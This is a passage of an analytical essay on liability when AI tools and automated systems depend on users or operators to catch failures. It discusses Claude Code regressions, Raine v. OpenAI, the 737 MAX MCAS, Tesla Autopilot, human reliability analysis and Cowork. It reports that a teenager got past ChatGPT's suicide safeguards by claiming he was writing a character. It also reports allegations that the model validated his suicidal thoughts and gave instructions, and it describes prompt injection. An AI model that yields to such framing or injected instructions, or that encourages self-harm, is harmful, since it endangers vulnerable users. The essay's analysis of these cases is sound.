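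The postmortem doesn't explain everything in her analysis. She dated a steep fall in the depth of Claude's reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking, which Cherny suspected, might account for the fall, but the postmortem doesn't list that feature among the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also reports one Reddit user's claim that the length limits stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

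### Checking for a hidden change before blaming the user

Anthropic's admission is more believable than Amazon's denial because a company gains little by inventing bugs in its own product. But the parts of the postmortem that clear Anthropic, such as its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, need outside evidence, as Amazon's explanation does.

The Claude Code case illustrates why anyone who blames a user ought to rule out a change in the product. If a programmer's requests worked in February and similar requests fail in March, a change in the software is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of skill. This inference is weaker if the work has become harder in the meantime, as often happens when a project grows.

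Hidden changes also make it harder to test a user's skill by replaying a disputed prompt. The result depends on the model, the system prompt, the effort setting and what the software has kept of the conversation. All three of Anthropic's faults were in the software around the model. They didn't affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model directly, so an investigator who replayed the prompts through the API would have missed them. Usually only the developer can recreate the exact conditions. A company's statement that it can't reproduce a failure is therefore weak evidence that the user caused it.

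Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers, test every system prompt change more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits. A more complete changelog would also help, because customers can't consider changes they don't know about.

Amazon could test its own explanation in a similar way. It could rebuild a copy of the December environment, give Kiro the same task with the same overly broad role a thousand times, and have engineers do the same task by hand. If Kiro almost never deleted the environment, Amazon would have good reason to call the tool's involvement a coincidence. If Kiro deleted it in a tenth of the runs and the engineers never did, "user error" would be a poor description of what went wrong, even though the role was misconfigured.

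## The misuse defense in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI cited its rules for users as a defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, "as millions of other teens use it", according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died on April 11, 2025. That August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims for wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. The parents allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him instructions and encouragement.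 OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI argued that, to the extent the death could be attributed to any cause, Adam had contributed to it through his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes this argument and lists the rules OpenAI relied on. Its terms of use barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian. They also prohibited using it for "suicide" or "self-harm" and bypassing its safeguards. Users had to accept that use was "at your sole risk" and agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also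 pointed to its FAQ page, which tells users to verify what ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", as Carrier Management reported, and that he had worked around its safeguards. The family's account supports part of this. They say that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him the number of the US suicide hotline (988), and that he easily got past these messages by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character".

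OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, pointing out that he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The company said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. It also claimed protection under Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from liability for content on their sites, though it is uncertain whether the law covers text written by a company's own AI model.

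If OpenAI is right about the facts, a teenager already in serious danger received repeated advice to get help and deliberately evaded the protections. No company can make a general-purpose chatbot harmless to everyone who sets out to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

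### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He was referring to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models' behavior. According to the lawsuit, it required GPT-4o to refuse requests for help with self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. If that is accurate, the safeguard was easy to get past partly because of OpenAI's design, since a model that has to assume good intentions will tend to accept that a question is about a fictional character.

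The family also argues that OpenAI had plenty of warning. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT itself brought up suicide 1,275 times. The family calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

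These figures don't contradict OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals, and neither count resolves much of the dispute. Each referral is evidence that Adam received good advice, but also that the software had detected a danger. A referral means very little if ChatGPT went on to help with a plan instead of refusing to discuss methods, so anyone trying to decide between the two accounts would have to read the conversations in order.

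### How American law treats misuse

Product liability is mostly state law, and this case falls under California's. A company there can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design caused the injury and the company can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines make the consumer-expectations argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

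The consumer-expectations test covers products that people use "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", so a maker is responsible for more than the uses it recommends. For example, screwdriver manufacturers know that people open paint cans with their products, even though they don't intend this use. A manufacturer whose screwdrivers shatter under light pressure can't escape liability by saying they were only for screws.

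Misuse is a complete defense only in unusual cases. California's standard jury instructions require the company to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. So foreseeability usually decides the matter, since a company that could have expected the misuse had a chance to design for it or warn about it.

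Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a company pays. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility between the parties by percentage, as a Florida jury did between Tesla and a driver who was using Autopilot. California has applied this to strict liability since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), and an injured person who was mostly at fault can still recover something. In a hypothetical case, if a jury valued the parents' loss of their son's companionship at $10 million and assigned 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to Adam and 20% to other people, OpenAI would pay $5 million.

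In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as lost companionship, so any fault the jury assigns to others would reduce what OpenAI owes for those losses. Lawyers also tend to list every defense they might need, because they can lose one they leave out. OpenAI may have included "unforeseeable use" mainly as a precaution.

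If a jury considered Adam's share of the fault, it would have to compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful 16-year-old with the same knowledge and experience, which is the standard California applies to minors. How juries will divide fault between AI companies and their users is hard to predict. In *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, a lawyer named Yaghoubtil says, "This type of litigation has not been tested."

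Causation, a separate question from misuse, may be OpenAI's better argument. The family has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. American courts have traditionally hesitated to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, because they treated it as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, but they don't clear OpenAI by themselves, because someone who harms an unusually vulnerable person is generally still liable for making that person's condition worse.

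### What a rule in the terms of use can prove

OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm supports its claim of misuse but weakens its claim that the use was unforeseeable. The ban suggests that OpenAI expected some people to try, since companies rarely prohibit things they can't imagine. The crisis messages are stronger evidence of this, because OpenAI had built them for this kind of conversation.

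The use was also far from extraordinary. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published a month before it answered the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users the company reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. Many of them were probably looking for comfort rather than help with a plan, and it would be strange to say that they had all misused the product. The estimate came after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in 2024, but it would be very hard to argue that a company with a chatbot this popular couldn't foresee such conversations.

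A broken rule is relevant to blame only if following it would have prevented the harm, and OpenAI's rules differ a good deal in this respect.

The age rule looks weak. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT with a parent's consent, so they were among its intended users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), which covers newer lawsuits by state attorneys general, reports that the company gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. If Adam's parents had consented to his using ChatGPT for homework, he would have used the same model, and it could have written the same replies. Consent might have helped if it had led his parents to monitor his use, but ChatGPT had no parental controls until five months after he died.

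The advice to verify ChatGPT's output is hardly relevant here. Verification protects people from false statements, and it would have protected the lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him dangerous information, and checking whether that information was true would not have made him safer.

OpenAI's best argument is that its rules prohibit bypassing safeguards, and inventing a fictional character to get an answer is a deliberate act. The argument is weaker the easier the safeguards were to bypass. A company can reasonably hold a user responsible for defeating a protection if doing so takes hours of technical work, but if one sentence about a story is enough, the company should have found this out in testing. OpenAI could measure how much the fictional excuse weakens its safeguards by running the same distressing conversations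 many times, with and without the excuse, and counting how often the model gives dangerous help.

Adam may not have known these rules. People seldom read terms of use, and clicking "agree" is poor evidence that a 16-year-old understood them. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and a minor's heirs can do so if the minor dies. A company generally cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for a defective product. The California Supreme Court established this kind of liability in the state in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), where it refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility. The "sole risk" clause may therefore give OpenAI little defense against the design claim, though the company can still cite it as a warning.

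In a safety case, "users will not use the product for self-harm" is an operator assumption. To support it, a company would need to know how many users break the rule against self-harm in its terms of use, and what happens when they do. The rule itself doesn't provide that information. The assumption is particularly weak for a teenager or anyone else in a suicidal crisis, because their judgment is impaired when the rule matters.

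### Warnings and safer designs

OpenAI counts crisis messages in its defense, but these work mostly as warnings, and American law has become less willing to accept a warning in place of a safer product. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. In 1965 it wrote that a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. By 1998 it held that a maker who can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. It reasoned that a warning may not reach some people, and that others may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it.

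Plaintiffs often claim both defective design and failure to warn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar suit against OpenAI in which the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, made both claims. Under a warning theory, OpenAI should have told users and parents that ChatGPT could reinforce suicidal thoughts. Under a design theory, it should have built ChatGPT to stop engaging with a suicide plan, whatever reason the user gave, or to bring in another person.

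Safer designs have drawbacks too, and a jury weighing risks against benefits would have to consider them. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide would cut off people who had found the courage to mention it, and it would be useless to a novelist or a worried friend. Alerting a parent could put a teenager with an abusive parent in more danger. These are good reasons not to refuse every conversation about suicide, but much weaker reasons to keep answering a user's questions about methods after that user has shown signs of danger many times.

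OpenAI has changed the product since the family sued. Parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents limit how their children use ChatGPT and alert parents if the system determines that a teenager may be in distress. The company also set up an expert council on well-being. In February, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify if the user seemed to need support, and that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

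Long conversations matter because OpenAI had acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation goes on. Adam couldn't have been expected to know this. This degradation also raises a question about the testing GPT-4o passed before release, because a model can do well on short tests and still fail someone who talks to it for months.

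California juries can consider later safety changes as evidence in a strict liability claim, but not as proof of negligence. The changes suggest that OpenAI could have built parental controls earlier, but not that the controls would have saved Adam. Parental controls also rely on an operator, in this case a parent who knows that the child uses ChatGPT, sets up the controls, and sees the alert in time, so they are likely to help the children of attentive parents most.

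### Where the case stands

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with similar suits. Its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused challenges to the complaints, which delayed any decision on whether the families' legal theories were sound. The order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Lawyers told the judge that the number could reach 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expected the litigation to take years. In October, four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

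The court will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, since strict liability doesn't apply to services. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the Raines could still argue negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

A Florida ruling favors the families on this point. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the company's chatbots. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and its distinction would be hard to apply to *Raine*. Missing parental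 controls are clearly a matter of design, but the family also objects to what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI could call that expression.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let another suit against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide, proceed. The judge decided only that the case needn't wait for a related one in state court, and didn't address misuse or whether ChatGPT is a product.

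In cases about violence against other people, OpenAI has also argued that it couldn't foresee what its users would do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it couldn't have known what the man who attacked Florida State University in April 2025 was planning. This argument is more plausible than the claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable, because it concerns one person's intentions, while the misuse defense depends on whether a company could expect a general kind of use. The argument would be harder to make in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the families allege that OpenAI's safety team identified the attacker as a threat eight months earlier and urged the company to tell the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't, and Altman has apologized.

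Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the company's public statements about safety, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix describe the October suits as mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents, and falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If the states prove this, it would also weaken OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use, because a parent who has heard from the company that a product is safe for teenagers has little reason to look for a clause saying that users use it at their own risk.

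## Safety assessments that assumed alert operators: the Boeing 737 MAX and Tesla Autopilot

OpenAI's terms of use rely on people following them, but include no estimate of how many will. An aircraft maker has to state its assumptions about pilots in a formal safety assessment, which a regulator reviews before the plane can carry passengers. So when Boeing's assumption about 737 MAX pilots proved wrong, investigators could compare it with what the crews did. Tesla similarly relied on Autopilot drivers, and a regulator and a jury have since examined that decision.

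### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up when the plane is already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this angle, called the angle of attack, gets too steep, the wings stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

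MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor. They then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

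A faulty sensor could set MCAS off while the plane was flying normally. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated this danger "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on the scale aircraft engineers use. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, pull the nose back up without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure they had memorized for a runaway stabilizer. It also assumed that they would act immediately. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

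The guidance that the NTSB quotes doesn't define "immediate". The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX (2020) gives four seconds as the usual assumption. According to the report, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic.

The rating affects how reliable the equipment has to be. Engineers usually accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure only once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. If a bad sensor sets off MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours and crews fail to recover with probability *h*, the result is 0.00001 × *h* crashes per flight hour. To keep that rate below one in a billion, *h* has to be below 0.0001, so crews would have to recover more than 9,999 times out of 10,000.

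Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer and not a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. Boeing had pilots repeat the simulator assessment and kept the rating.

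### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They raised it again with the switches on the control wheel, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. Extending the flaps stopped this for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

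After the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of this kind of failure to the flight manual and to tell pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor fault on March 10, 2019. Its crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS activation. But the nose was still too low, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Ethiopia's preliminary report says the first officer tried to adjust the stabilizer by hand and told the captain it wasn't working. The flight data suggest the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

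These crews had a much harder problem than the pilots in Boeing's simulator. A shaking control column and disagreeing speed readings call for different procedures than a runaway stabilizer does, and the pilots had to work out which to do first while flying the plane. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

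There is good evidence that a better response could have saved both planes. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after moving the cutout switches and adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 361 flight hours. In comments on Ethiopia's final report in December 2022, US investigators wrote that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and objected to a draft that blamed MCAS alone. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review of the MAX, also described a "training challenge" in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (2019).

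But even the crew that landed didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. They countered several MCAS activations before they realized that the plane was pushing its own nose down. The captain then switched the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. The NTSB concluded that the responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. In its report, the NTSB examined whether the assessment reasonably predicted what pilots would do, and did not judge the pilots themselves. A few excellent crews wouldn't be enough to make that prediction safe to rely on.

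Boeing also had a lot of influence over how much training pilots received. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A manufacturer can reasonably rely on training to make a system safe, but not on more training than it tells airlines their pilots will need.

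The FAA also lacked important information about MCAS. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across separate documents and groups. The experts thought that if FAA staff had understood the whole function, they would probably have demanded a further analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

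The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop tools for checking such assumptions. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how often people would make errors with a particular aircraft design.

Boeing's eventual fix relied much less on pilots. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training before airlines could fly the MAX again, but training alone would not have stopped a single faulty sensor from causing the same emergency.

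### Autopilot and the driver who has to keep watching

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The better such a system works, the harder it is to supervise, because the driver may go for hours without needing to do anything. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

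The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
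- In 145, the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering.

An attentive driver could easily have avoided many of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 crashes with sufficient data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 500 feet in that time. In 82% of the cases where NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

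The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which mainly tested whether their hands were on the wheel, and NHTSA found the same pattern across all hardware versions. A company could still use the crash figures to blame the drivers, since paying attention would have prevented the crashes. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers because its checks were weak for such a capable system. The result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do, which led to foreseeable misuse.

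Some of the problem lay in the controls. In the rival systems NHTSA tested, the automatic steering resumed after a driver adjusted the wheel. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted, and enough force turned the automatic steering off while the cruise control kept the car moving. Drivers who didn't realize this could drift off the road. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other makers used words such as "assist".

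NHTSA established that a particular, avoidable kind of crash kept happening when drivers didn't pay the attention that Autopilot's design required. This doesn't establish that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device has gone off, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Two million cars had the system, and most drivers may have supervised it well.

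In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of those cars for a software update, stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to NHTSA, one of the remedy's five parts was an option to turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever, so that a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control and be more likely to notice that automatic steering was off.

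Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 later crashes and troubling results from early tests of updated cars. It also notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Drivers who overestimate Autopilot are probably among the least likely to choose stricter supervision.

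By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how many drivers now watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns the failure of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, to detect when poor visibility has impaired it and to warn the driver properly.

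### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

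In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. The jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the damages for Benavides's estate at $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

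The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla hadn't warned drivers properly.

Tesla has a strong argument that McGee alone was to blame. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. He hadn't read the warnings either. Tesla said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that holding it liable would discourage companies from offering new safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake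 for imaginary threats and get hit from behind.

These objections are good ones against the claim about braking, but they are weaker against the other two design claims, which concern whether Tesla should have let McGee rely on Autopilot there at all. The Chamber is right that neither feature was standard in 2019. But General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, and that system had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla could have done something similar. It is less certain that this would have saved Benavides, because McGee might have reached for his phone in any car.

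The jury's division of fault is therefore defensible. McGee could have avoided the crash most easily, by leaving the phone on the floor, but Tesla had sold him a system that gave drivers reason to think they could look away.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury in that case accepted Tesla's argument entirely and put no blame on the company.

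In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $128 million. Tesla wants the court to remove the punitive damages, and cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected them over another Autopilot crash. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

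### What has to be true before an operator counts as a safeguard

Nuclear engineers and medical device makers have long had ways to check whether people can do the tasks a safety argument depends on. They first specify who the operators are, how they are trained and where they will work. Boeing could at least assume that its operators would be licensed airline pilots. Tesla sold Autopilot to anyone who could buy the car and drive it, so its safety argument had to cover people who were tired, distracted or convinced the car could drive itself.

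The engineers then estimate how often operators will fail. Nuclear engineers call this human reliability analysis. One method, SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, starts with a 1% chance that an operator will misdiagnose a problem under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies this by a factor for each condition that makes the job harder or easier. As an illustration, take an operator facing a moderately complex emergency under extreme stress, with poorly designed alarms:

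| Condition added | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1 | 1% |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5% |
| Moderately complex problem | 2 | 10% |
| Poorly designed displays or alarms | 10 | About 50% |

Multiplying by all three factors would give 100%, so SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavorable. If *M* is the product of the multipliers, the estimate is

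0.01 × *M* / (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1).

With *M* = 100, this comes to about 50%.

Idaho National Laboratory designed SPAR-H for nuclear control rooms, so its figures don't measure how often pilots would mishandle an MCAS failure. But even under ordinary conditions, SPAR-H assumes a 1% failure rate, which is 100 times the maximum of 1 in 10,000 that the earlier calculation required. A rough estimate of this kind would have given an analyst good reason to question the "major" rating.

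Two people looking at the same misleading display tend to make the same mistake, so a second operator helps less than one might expect. The peer reviews that Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage may have the same weakness, which SPAR-H can be used to estimate. If each person would miss a problem 10% of the time and they strongly influence each other, the SPAR-H formula gives the second person a (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%, chance of missing what the first missed. Both would then miss the problem 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

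These numbers are rough. When researchers compared such methods with the performance of real crews in a Norwegian simulator, different methods and analysts often gave very different estimates for the same task. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of five can still be useful, because the company has to state how much it is relying on people, and others can then challenge the figure.

Medical device makers also have to watch people use the product. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 usability guidance says they should identify critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm, and then test the finished device in realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each group of users. If nurses and patients will both use an insulin pump, for instance, the company needs 15 of each. Its own employees generally can't take part, and participants should get only as much training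 as real users would. When someone makes a serious error, the company has to find out why and consider changing the design, since regulators prefer a safer design to another warning or more training.

A test pilot wouldn't count as a typical user under these rules, and a simulator without the accompanying alarms wouldn't be realistic. A comparable test of Autopilot would keep ordinary owners in the car long enough to get bored, then measure whether they noticed a hazard.

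A usability test with 15 people can reveal common problems but is too small to measure rare ones. If a design confuses one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will have trouble (1 − 0.9^15). If it confuses one in 100, the chance is only 14%. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. A company that needs its users to catch 99% of dangerous errors therefore needs far more data than a usability test provides. A developer of AI agents may be able to collect that data from everyday use, by recording what people approve and mixing in harmless test cases that they should refuse.

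## Asking users to catch an AI agent's dangerous actions: Claude Code and Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which could do for office workers much of what Claude Code did for programmers. They could give it access to a folder, describe a task in ordinary language and leave it to work through the files. Anthropic first offered it only on plans that cost at least $100 a month, but added it to the $20 plan within four days.

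Anthropic warned these new users about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Its help page advised people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, limit its web access to trusted sites and "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

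Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, objected that it wasn't fair to ask this last thing of "regular non-programmer users". When he tried Cowork, he asked which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to being ready, and it began by running a command that listed recently changed files. Willison could read the command, and he worked out from the folder's address that Cowork was probably confined to a walled-off part of his computer. Most office workers would have had no way to tell whether the command was normal or suspicious.

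Willison also gave Anthropic credit for honesty, since it can try to filter out attacks but can't guarantee that none will get through. His objection still stands, because people may be unable to follow a warning even when it describes the danger accurately.

As of November 2026, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* still contains the sentence about suspicious actions, but it now adds that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". They should look instead for signs such as Claude opening files they didn't mention or doing more than they asked. This is better advice, because people know what they asked for even if they can't read code. The page also recommends a separate working folder and backups, which protect users even if they don't notice a problem.

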